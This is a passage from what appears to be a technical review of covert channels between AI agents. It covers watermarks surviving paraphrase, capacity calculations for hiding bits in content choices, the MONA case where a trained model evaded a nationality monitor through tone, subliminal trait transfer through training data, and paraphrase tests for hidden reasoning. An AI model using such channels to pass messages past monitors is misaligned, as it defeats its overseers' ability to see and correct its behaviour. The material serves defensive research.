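| SemStamp | Sentence meaning | 96.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% | 58.6% | 0.20 |
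| PMark | Sentence meaning | 98.0% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 77.0% | 0.34 |
| SAMark | Sentence meaning | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 0.69 |

Instructing the paraphraser to avoid the original words nearly halved the detection rate for Kirchenbauer's watermark but hardly affected SAMark's. A defender can add this instruction with little effort, but it only helps against signals in the wording.

Survival rates for the same watermark differ widely between studies. In the *AliMark* tests, the detector recognized almost none of the texts with Kirchenbauer's watermark after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that one paraphrase eliminated every detection of that watermark and 58 of 59 detections of SynthID. But the signal from Kirchenbauer's watermark was already weak in that study, where the detector caught only 30% of the texts carrying it before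 paraphrasing.

Sentence-level results also vary. *PMark* (2025) reports detection rates above 75% for one version of that scheme after GPT-3.5 rewrote whole paragraphs, while Li and colleagues measured 20% to 29% with the same paraphraser. The studies used different models and settings. A sender can choose settings too, so one test in which a watermark disappears is weak evidence that paraphrasing is a reliable defense. A signal below the detection threshold in one text may still be detectable across many.

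Sentence-level marks have high survival rates but carry small payloads. A twenty-sentence AliMark text contains 160 signal bits, but they all come from a sequence the detector already knows, so it learns only whether the text is watermarked. SAMark picks one of four patterns at random for each text, and its detector infers which one was used. A sender could instead choose the pattern to convey up to two bits per text, though Huo and colleagues didn't measure how often the detector infers it correctly.

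These schemes also require a lot of computing and a lot of freedom in choosing what to write next. SAMark generates about 47 tokens for each one it keeps. Its tests used open-ended writing, which allows far more possible next sentences than a routine status report.

### Learning to undo a paraphrase

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, tested how much a paraphrase reveals about the original wording. They used three open models to paraphrase Reddit comments and machine-written replies to them, then trained Mistral-7B on pairs of paraphrases and originals to reconstruct the originals from the paraphrases.

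The researchers measured success with BLEU, which scores how many words and phrases two texts share. Identical texts score 100. "Best of 100" means the closest of 100 attempts.

| Original text | Paraphrase itself | One attempt to invert it | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| Human-written | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| Human-written, paraphrased by GPT-4 | 21 | 26 | 41 |

For machine-written text, a single attempt doubled the overlap with the original. The best-of-100 scores are less relevant to a covert receiver, because picking the best attempt requires comparing all 100 with the original.

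The inversion model had not seen any paraphrases by GPT-4 during training but could still partly undo them. Paraphrasers evidently share habits in how they replace words, so what they do to a text is not fully random. Switching to another paraphraser may therefore offer less protection than it seems to. (GPT-4 also kept more of the original wording, which made its paraphrases easier to invert.)

Inversion required training. When Rivera Soto and colleagues prompted the three models, without training them, to reconstruct the original texts from their own paraphrases, the best of 100 attempts averaged only 8 to 11. They didn't test whether inversion restores a watermark or a payload. A reconstruction can resemble the original in style and vocabulary but still differ in the words that carried the code.

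### Error correction and length

A sender can compensate for a paraphraser by adding redundancy. An error-correcting code turns a short payload into a longer string, so the receiver can recover the payload even if some of the string arrives wrong. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) spreads 7 bits over each block of 63 tokens, with a code that can correct 15 errors per block. Its texts were 500 tokens long, enough for seven full blocks, and one correct block counted as a detection.

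After DIPPER rewrote the texts, the detector recognized 57% to 60% of them, with a false alarm rate below 1%. An older version that ignored how reliable each token was recognized 49% to 52%. But both detectors were given the payload to look for. A covert receiver would have to pick the right one out of 128 possibilities, so these rates overstate how often it would succeed. The watermark also made the text less predictable to a language model, which a monitor might notice.

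*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) explains why longer texts help here too. Every token that the paraphraser leaves unchanged still counts toward the correct payload, while the replacements mostly add noise, which averages out. This robustness did not hold against a paraphraser trained to remove word-level watermarks. But such training may only work against the decoder it targets. In a test by Mansouri and colleagues, a paraphraser trained to defeat the ordinary *z* statistic reduced its detection performance almost to chance, but their own detector still had an AUC above 0.8.

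Paraphrasing slows a word-level signal but does not necessarily stop it. If paraphrasing halves the surviving surplus, the receiver needs four times as much text. With the *Chainwash* averages and ideal coding, a 20-bit payload would take about 370 tokens without rewriting (2 messages of 200 tokens each), 5,200 after one rewrite (26 messages) and 18,000 after five (about 90 messages).

An operator can therefore make a paraphraser more effective by limiting how much text a receiver can combine. A receiver that starts each task without access to earlier messages cannot add up their counts, but it also loses the legitimate information in them.

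## Information carried by the content of a message

A paraphraser that preserves the content of a message also preserves any information the sender conveys through that content. Better paraphrasers can remove more of what the sender hides in the wording, but they will still have this limit because it follows from what it means to rewrite a text faithfully.

### Meaning and wording

With Anderson's equivalence classes, each of which holds all the texts that mean the same thing, one can specify a text in two steps, by naming its class and then picking out the text within it. Entropy splits in the same way. If *T* is the text and *S* its sense, or meaning, then

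H(*T*) = H(*S*) + H(*T* | *S*).

The first term on the right is the average number of bits needed to specify the meaning. The second is the average number needed to specify the wording for someone who already knows the meaning. The split is exact because each text belongs to only one class.

Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, build a theory of efficient communication on this kind of grouping. One of their examples has four texts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.97 bits. The first two texts share one meaning and the last two share another, so the meanings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The remaining bit is the choice between two equally likely wordings. An ideal paraphraser makes that bit useless to a receiver but preserves the 0.97 bits carried by the meaning.

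Researchers can estimate the meaning part of the entropy for real language models. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect when a model is making up its answers. They asked a model the same question ten times, grouped two answers together if each implied the other, and computed the entropy of the groups. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. An operator could use the same procedure to measure how much the content of an agent's messages varies in ordinary use. An estimate from ten samples can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so measuring a free choice among hundreds of possible contents would take many more samples.

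Whether two answers have the same meaning depends on the purpose. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings, although the difference would not matter to someone who only wanted the year. A rewriter must also decide whether to preserve such differences. If it keeps dates as written, the sender can signal by choosing how precise to be. Cutting every date to the year prevents this.

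Longer texts leave more room to hide information in the choice of facts. When the same researchers had GPT-4 regenerate sentences of a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Models vary their content this way even when they hide nothing, so a monitor has little reason to suspect any particular selection of facts.

### Why a faithful rewrite keeps the payload

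Mutual information, written I(*B*; *T*), is the number of bits that a reader learns on average about one thing, *B*, from seeing another, *T*. Here *B* is the payload and *R* is the rewritten text. Call the rewrite faithful if a reader can recover the original meaning *S* from *R*. The limit then takes three lines to prove:

1. Seeing *R* and *S* together reveals no more than seeing *R* alone, because *R* already reveals *S*. So I(*B*; *R*) = I(*B*; *R*, *S*).
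2. A reader who sees both can take in the meaning first and the rest of the text afterwards. So I(*B*; *R*, *S*) = I(*B*; *S*) + I(*B*; *R* | *S*).
3. The last term is what the new wording adds about the payload, and it cannot be negative. So I(*B*; *R*) ≥ I(*B*; *S*).

The rewritten text therefore carries at least as much information about the payload as the meaning did. The proof holds however capable or random the paraphraser is. It also holds if the sender and receiver share a secret key, since every term can be conditioned on the key.

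A better paraphraser can reduce only the term I(*B*; *R* | *S*). This term reaches zero if the new wording depends on the original text only through its meaning, which leaves exactly I(*B*; *S*). That is also zero if the sender hides the whole payload in synonym choices, so an ideal paraphraser would remove such a payload completely.

Real paraphrasers lose some of the meaning, which weakens the limit but doesn't abolish it. If a reader of the new text is still unsure of the original meaning by H(*S* | *R*) bits, then

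I(*B*; *R*) ≥ I(*B*; *S*) − H(*S* | *R*).

Someone who has the rewritten text *R* and then learns the exact meaning *S* gains at most H(*S* | *R*) bits of information about anything, including the payload. A rewriter therefore has to discard at least one bit of meaning for every hidden bit it removes from the content.

A paraphrase can discard some of a message's meaning without removing the payload. In Anwar and colleagues' test of six planted signals, one signal was whether a loan summary interpreted the applicant's education and job favorably or unfavorably. After the aggressive paraphrase, 83% of the pairs of adjacent words were new and some of the facts had changed. The receiver still read the signal correctly every time because the paraphraser had kept the slant. Watermarks in the meaning of sentences survive paraphrasing well for the same reason.

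### Ten bits in an ordinary note

Suppose an agent writes a note for new staff on why they should back up their work. The note gives five reasons, which make equal sense in any order, and one illustration. The agent could choose any of eight equally good illustrations, such as a stolen laptop, a spilled coffee or a flooded office.

The choice of one of eight illustrations can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Five reasons can appear in 5! = 120 orders, which can carry log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. Together, these choices produce 960 versions of the note that a monitor would find equally acceptable, enough to carry 9.9 bits. If the note is about a kilobyte long, its content alone can carry more than three times the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt reported for their best schemes after paraphrasing.

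A paraphraser can change every sentence of the note without affecting these choices. For example, the stolen laptop may become a computer that someone took from a car, but the third reason stays third. The table shows what happens if the paraphraser also changes the content.

| What the rewriter does | Bits in the illustration | Bits in the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords every sentence | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
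| Also sorts the reasons by a fixed rule | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Also picks a new illustration at random in half of the notes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Uses the same illustration in every note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that a rewriter can remove most of the capacity by overriding only half of the choices. The receiver can't tell which notes the rewriter changed. It reads the right illustration in 56% of cases, which are the half that the rewriter left alone and the one in eight of the others where the random pick matched the original. By the capacity formula used earlier, that leaves 0.8 of the 3 bits.

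The reader loses nothing here because, by assumption, the order and the illustration don't matter. If the agent had ranked the reasons by importance, sorting them alphabetically would remove information the reader wanted.

### The loan summaries

The best-known case of a model learning to signal through content is in *MONA*, where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarized the application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A second model read the summaries and penalized any mention or hint of nationality.

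The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve a model's accuracy. They marked applicants whose income exceeded their expenses for acceptance and the rest for rejection, then reversed 30% of these decisions at random. After the reversals, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. A model could therefore be right 70% of the time using only the finances, and always right using nationality.

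The trained model performed better than it could have using the applicants' finances alone, and the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, and the model's performance dropped sharply.

The summaries differed in tone. In one pair, the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Both summaries reported these figures, but the Welsh applicant's summary described them as a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included a warning that very little disposable income was left.

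Pressure from the monitor does not seem to be why the model signaled through tone. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still signaled through tone. They suspect that the original model already tended to leave nationality out of its summaries, and that training built on this habit.

Anwar and colleagues made a similar model from Qwen-2.5-7B. Their training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalized explicit mentions of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy on the loan decisions, compared with 70% for the true rule about income and expenses.

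They then also gave the original, untrained model the summaries and the application with the nationality removed. Both versions made about 88% of the decisions correctly. The untrained model gained more from the summaries than the trained one, so the steganographic gap was not positive. If acceptances and rejections are equally common, 88% accuracy corresponds to 0.47 bits of information about the right decision, compared with 0.12 bits for the 70% accuracy that the finances allow.

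Neither version could name the applicant's nationality from the summary better than chance (they were right 44% and 46% of the time). But in these data, each nationality always has the same correct decision, and each correct decision matches only one nationality. A reader who knew that English applicants were always rejected could guess nationality from each decision and be right about 88% of the time. Mutual information includes what a text reveals to a reader with the right background knowledge, so a model without that knowledge can fail to extract information that the text contains.

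Such a signal can also become harder for other models to read as training continues. Farquhar and colleagues took summaries from successive stages of training and had an untrained model make the decisions from them. Early on, it did almost as well as the trained model. By the end, about half of the trained model's reward depended on the trained model making the decisions, which suggests that the summaries had come to contain cues that only the trained model read well. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first stage and attribute this to differences in the model's ability and the stability of training.

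### Visible signals and hidden ones

Farquhar and colleagues describe their result as steganography. In a forum comment, Karpov objects that a negative tone is legible and only its significance depends on the reader, so he prefers to call it dog-whistling. He also holds that steganography always involves illegible writing, but the word usually has a broader meaning. Simmons's prisoners, for instance, needed letters that the warden could read and find harmless. Karpov is right, though, that anyone who read these summaries could see the tone.

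The monitor missed the hidden message because it was instructed to look for nationality. It read one summary at a time, so it could not detect that an otherwise identical applicant from elsewhere would have received a more favorable one. A monitor that compared pairs of summaries, with only the applicant's nationality changed, would have had a good chance of detecting the difference. This test can be run without knowing the code, but someone has to suspect that nationality is the fact being passed on.

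Whether a signal survives paraphrasing is therefore separate from whether it is hidden. A code based on synonyms can be well hidden and still disappear when a paraphraser picks new words. The tone of the loan summaries is likely to survive rewording, but a monitor can learn to detect it. The choice among eight equally apt illustrations is harder to defend against, because it survives paraphrasing and each note looks normal on its own. An operator may handle visible signals better with a well-instructed monitor than with a rewriter, but has to take some of the choices away from the sender to deal with hidden ones.

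### Making the sender's choices again

Two recent results suggest that interfering with a message's content can limit hidden signals. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that signals in the content of a model's reasoning survive ordinary paraphrasing, but that a rewriter told which features to make uniform reduced exact recovery of the signals by 58 to 72 percentage points. In *Hand and Brain*, having a second model influence the choices themselves reduced measured capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, with 96% task accuracy.

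Both figures come from favorable conditions. For the first, the defender knew which feature of the content to make uniform, whereas an operator facing an unknown code would have to guess. The second comes from an artificial mathematics task in which the researchers knew the code and could measure capacity exactly.

A rewriter can remove a choice of content only by making that choice again. Replacing an illustration requires the ability to judge which illustrations are apt, and replacing a plan requires the ability to plan. A rewriter that remade every choice would be doing the whole task, which would make the sender unnecessary. The same problem rules out Lampson's purchase order for summaries.

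Omissions are especially hard to correct. A rewriter that sees only the message can delete or rearrange its contents, but it can't restore what the sender left out. For example, if the report is "The backup finished at 02:00 and took forty minutes", the rewriter can't add that there were no errors unless it can read the backup log. Standardizing which facts a message includes therefore requires access to the sender's sources. The operator then has to pay for a second reading of them and trust another model with any confidential material they contain.

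A rewriter weaker than the sender will also make worse choices. In the 2023 benchmark, the ideas that GPT-3.5 carried over from GPT-4 were part of the content. If GPT-3.5 had chosen its own approach to each problem, there would have been much less reason to use GPT-4.

Deleting content altogether can also reduce performance. When Zhou and May tested three models without letting them write out any reasoning, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on a set of science questions and by 28 to 43 points on mathematics problems. These results apply to reasoning traces, and a message between agents may contain more that the receiver doesn't need.

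### Choices that have a standard answer

The trade-off is milder than it sounds, because the receiver rarely needs all of a message's meaning. Under the inequality above, a rewriter must give up one bit of meaning for each hidden bit it removes from the content, but the lost meaning doesn't have to be useful. For example, a rewriter could make every note about backups mention a stolen laptop, and new staff would lose nothing.

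Many choices of content have a standard answer that an operator can enforce. Files can go in alphabetical order and events in chronological order. A weekly report can always cover the same points under the same headings. A program can use the language's built-in sorting function unless there is a stated reason to use another. These rules constrain prose much as a schema constrains structured data, but the sender still writes the sentences within the outline.

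The loan summaries would have been easy to standardize. Limiting them to the facts in the application, such as income and expenses, in a fixed order and without commentary, would leave little room for tone. The decisions would then be right at most 70% of the time, but the researchers preferred this outcome because the decisions would not depend on nationality. The rule would also stop a subtler method that the trained model in *MONA* sometimes used. It made a fairly good application look bad by stressing that the credit history was missing, although none of the applications included one.

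It helps to give the rules to the sender as well as the rewriter. An honest agent will then follow them from the start, so the rewriter has little to change, and the operator can investigate any message that breaks them. Checking that a summary has the five required facts in the right order is also much easier than judging whether its selection of facts is neutral.

Like a schema, a rule against commentary can suppress an honest warning as well as a hidden code. A summary may sound doubtful because the agent noticed a good reason for doubt. A separate field for concerns helps here too. However, unusual tasks often have no standard answer to enforce.

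The receiver does need to know about some choices, such as which of four equally good plans to carry out. The operator can ask the sender for all four and let the rewriter pick one at random or by a fixed rule, such as the lowest cost. This removes the 2 bits that the sender's pick could carry, if the sender can't adjust the costs to favor one plan. The sender still chooses which plans to list, so the rewriter would have to generate its own plans to remove the choice completely.

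Some content signals arise because training rewards them, and an operator who controls the training can remove the reward. Farquhar and colleagues trained a second version of their loan model in which the reward for a summary didn't depend on the later decision. Its summaries were more neutral, changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected the outcome, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality. When they instead scored each summary by the decision that a fixed, untrained model made from it, the signal in the tone came back. The method removes only the incentive created by training, and the researchers caution that a model could still pursue such a strategy for other reasons.

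## Traits passed between models through training data

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student can acquire traits of the teacher even if the text never mentions those traits. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It is a covert channel that works without a shared code or any intent to hide information. It could also happen among agents if an operator trains some agents on saved messages from others.

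### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They told the teacher in its system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a similar exchange, in which the prompt lists five numbers and asks for up to ten more, each with at most three digits. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.

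The student began as the same model without the owl prompt. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the filtered lists. Afterward, the student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Preferences also passed through computer code and written-out math reasoning. Teachers trained to behave badly in general passed on that behavior through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations.

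Several checks suggest that the lists contained no readable reference to the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues had other models judge the data and showed examples to a model in its prompt, and neither method identified the trait. Later studies routinely add a control student trained on data from a teacher with no special preference, because fine-tuning alone can shift a model's favorite animal. With this control, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through the data in all eight new tasks it tested.

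The effect is uneven, though. Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nature Asia's summary of the paper notes that favorite animals and trees are simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since shown that better letter counting, a backdoor (behavior that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks can also pass to a student, but the results were sensitive to the exact setup.

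### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, the trained model from which developers make more specialized versions. They also proved a result that helps explain this. Its core is short if the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

1. Let the teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. For a given input, a matrix *J* converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by about *J*Δ.
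2. One training step changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step.
3. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative.

So a small step on any input, even one unrelated to owls, either moves the student toward the teacher or doesn't move it along that direction. A student with different starting weights has its own matrix *K*, and its output differs from the teacher's by some gap *g*. The overlap is then η(*K*Δ) · *g*, which can be positive or negative, so the steps from different inputs may cancel out.

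*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a first step close to the starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student learned to copy only the teacher outputs that do not stand for any digit, yet it still became better at recognizing digits. The overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to this improvement.

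The proof doesn't directly cover the owl teacher either, because a system prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect on the model's internal activity as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

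### What normalization and filtering can do

Character normalization has almost nothing to remove from these lists, because they contain only digits and separators in a format the filter has already enforced. Normalizing them is still worthwhile in case someone has planted invisible characters, but the numbers the teacher generated carry the trait. A faithful rewriter has to keep those numbers, as it would any other payload in the content.

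Lists of numbers can easily hold such a signal. A number from 0 to 999 can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so a list of ten can carry about 100 bits and 10,000 lists about a million. Picking out one animal from 64 takes 6 bits. The teacher uses this capacity inefficiently, but it only has to make some numbers slightly more likely.

A content filter would work if the numbers had a meaningful connection to the trait. A model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this idea by adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They infer that accidental links inside the model play a key role, and a person reading the lists cannot identify those links.

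### Rewriting the training data

Researchers have rewritten different parts of the data, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the prompts. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) similarly replaced the instructions around each math problem with one of 5,184 rewordings by GPT-5, but kept the problem and the teacher's reasoning.

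Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, regenerated the answers instead. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. Then they took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists did not preserve the order of the teacher's numbers.

Two other studies used ordinary sentences. Gisler and colleagues had the biased model do the paraphrasing, while *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) had a different model paraphrase every sample.

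| Change to the data | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers shuffled across all the teacher's lists | Cloud and colleagues; Schrodi and colleagues | Transfer much weaker |
| Numbers redrawn with the teacher's frequencies | Tang and colleagues | 40–92% of the transfer left in Pythia models, 5–36% in OLMo models |
| Prompts paraphrased | Schrodi and colleagues | Transfer weaker |
| Instructions around math problems reworded | Yanagisawa and colleagues | Trait still acquired in many configurations |
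| Unrelated sentences paraphrased by the biased model | Gisler and colleagues | Preference up by 2.1 to 19.1 points, depending on the animal |
| Every sample paraphrased by a different model | Draganov and colleagues | Planted sentiment survived |

The first two rows conflict. Shuffling the numbers keeps their frequencies, so it should have had little effect if frequencies alone could carry the trait. Tang and colleagues suggest that models differ in how much of the signal lies in the frequencies and how much in the order. Their models were also much smaller than those in the shuffling tests and had not been trained to follow instructions. So shuffling may not remove the trait from every model's data.

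The two tests with reworded prompts also gave different results, and accounts of the first differ. Gisler and colleagues report that paraphrasing the prompts reduced the transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe write that it destroyed the signal. Yanagisawa and colleagues may have found a weaker effect because they changed only the standard instructions and left each math problem as it was. Neither test involved rewriting the teacher's answers, so both are weak evidence about the effect of doing so.

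The experiment by Gisler and colleagues is more directly relevant to rewriters. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from an unbiased model. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants, 2.1 for wolves and 3.6 for owls, though the owl result could be chance.

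The student picked up the preference even when the text contradicted it. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased sentences that attacked dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same sentences by an unbiased model had no significant effect.

A paraphraser can therefore add a trait to training data as well as remove one. An operator who cleans a dataset with a copy of the student's base model may pass that copy's unnoticed traits to the student. The operator should choose a paraphraser with a different base model, for the reasons given below.

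The sentiment that survived in *Phantom Transfer* probably spread by a different mechanism, since it passed between unrelated models and traits hidden in number lists rarely do. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the data, which people and models could often identify by reading it. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues likewise found that signals in numbers are harder for people to detect than signals in ordinary language, but transfer less well between model families. A paraphraser may preserve traces in ordinary language because they are part of the meaning, like the tone of the loan summaries. A careful monitor might find them, though the judges and filters in *Phantom Transfer* did not stop the transfer.

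### Many faint signals

A covert message between agents has to work when the receiver reads it, whereas subliminal learning works through training, which changes the receiver itself. This is why a model that saw examples of the owl data in its prompt couldn't identify the trait, while a model trained on the data acquired it. Blank and colleagues found that each example pushes the student slightly but consistently toward the trait. The pushes add up over thousands of examples, much as the signal from a weak watermark does over a long text, and the result stays in the weights after the data are gone.

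The amount of training data strongly affects whether a student acquires its teacher's trait. Feng and colleagues trained students on lists from a teacher that preferred cats. With 25,800 lists, a student whose weights could all change named cats as its favorite animal only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the same kind of student acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small dataset was less effective than using more varied data, as most students trained 40 times on 10,000 lists acquired less of the preference than students trained twice on 25,800 different lists.

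An operator could therefore limit how many different examples a student gets from any one teacher, but no single limit is safe for every training method. Many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. With the smallest adapter, 25,800 lists were enough for the student to name cats 87% of the time. The results with 500,000 lists show that the effect also occurs without adapters, contrary to the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

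Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only if the student has the same system prompt as in training. In one set of students, the preference for wolves reached 50.4% with the original prompt but never exceeded 13.1% with no system prompt. A safety test that uses a different prompt can therefore miss the trait.

Changing the training method may work better than rewriting the data. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalized the student for departing from the original model's output probabilities, most heavily at the start of training. Averaged over five models, the increase in the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal fell from 3.0 points to 0.2 with number lists, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with math reasoning. The students kept almost all their improvement in math (22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty). In their tests, the penalty was more reliable than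 rewording the prompts.

However, the same method failed in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, and Feng and colleagues found that other penalties for differing from the original model made the transfer stronger. Those other penalties mostly limited changes to the weights, not to the output probabilities, which may explain the difference. Until someone compares the two kinds of penalty directly, an operator who adds one should check that it reduces the trait in their own model.

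### Different base models for teacher and student

An operator can also leave the data unchanged and train a student whose base model differs from the teacher's, which makes it less sensitive to the signal. If the trait depends on accidental links inside the teacher, a student without those links learns little of the trait from the data. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o.

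Tang and colleagues measured this protection in small models whose starting weights and training data they knew. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
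| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is much weaker but still too frequent to be chance, so it does not require a shared starting model. Using different models also gives uneven protection, and one pair of Pythia models with different starting weights and data order produced a gain of 61.1 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after very long training that also damaged the student's general ability, so they may overstate the practical risk.

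Giving the teacher and student different base models protects much less against the transfer of traits if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probability of every possible next word, so a paraphraser has no teacher's text to rewrite. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up the preference more strongly than it did from a teacher with its own base model. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000, so limiting the number of examples would hardly help.

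A trait can pass between models even through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own answers, each scored once by a judge model, and the student still acquired the judge's hidden preference. They detected no transfer when the judge was a different model. Using a different base model can therefore protect a student when rewriting is impossible.

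The main drawback of this defense is that it limits which models developers can use. Developers often train a model on its own output or that of a close relative, and they would have to stop doing this or accept the risk. They also have to know which models share a base, which may not be clear from a product's name. The advantage is that the training data stay exactly as the teacher wrote them, without the errors that a paraphraser can introduce.

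## Paraphrasing as a test for hidden reasoning

Researchers also use paraphrasing to check whether a model's text holds information that readers miss. The sender and the receiver are the same model, which writes a reasoning trace and then uses it to reach an answer. If the answers get worse when a paraphraser rewrites the trace, the original wording may have carried useful information that the paraphrase removed. Researchers can run this test without knowing how the information was encoded. But answers can also get worse for other reasons, and hidden information can survive the paraphrase.

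### Early tests on short traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used paraphrasing to test a 175-billion-parameter model for hidden reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning traces were mostly three to six sentences long. A language model paraphrased the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the tested model continued the reasoning in its own words and chose an answer. The researchers did not paraphrase whole traces, because the last steps almost always state the answer. They also hid the question from the paraphraser to keep it from steering the reasoning toward the right answer.

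Accuracy with paraphrased reasoning closely matched accuracy with the original on almost all the tasks, so Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode information that improved the answers. They had reason to suspect that it might, because training rewarded correct answers and may have indirectly rewarded short ones, which favors packing more information into each word. Training may also have penalized some kinds of reasoning, which favors disguising them.

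A paraphrase can remove a benefit only if the reasoning trace provides one, and most of these traces provided little. Reasoning raised accuracy on algebra word problems from 28% to 43%. On six other sets it added between 0.8 and 4.4 percentage points, and on the eighth it lowered accuracy. The finding therefore depends mainly on the algebra problems. The model also wrote the end of each trace itself, so it could have used a code there.

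### Retraining on paraphrased traces

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which gives a code more opportunity to develop. Paraphrasing the trace while such a model is still reasoning can distract the model with an unfamiliar style, even if the model uses no code. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, found that asking a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7%.

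Roger, who also co-wrote the 2023 paraphrasing benchmark, used a different procedure:

1. Collect correct reasoning traces from a model that has been through reinforcement learning.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
3. Take the base model, as it was before the reinforcement learning, and fine-tune one copy on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

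Each copy writes its own reasoning in the style it has learned, so neither is interrupted. If the trained model needed a code in the wording, the copy that learned from paraphrases should do worse than the other.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes repeating the test on that model.

| | Roger's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
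| Source of the traces | Early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Late but not final version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
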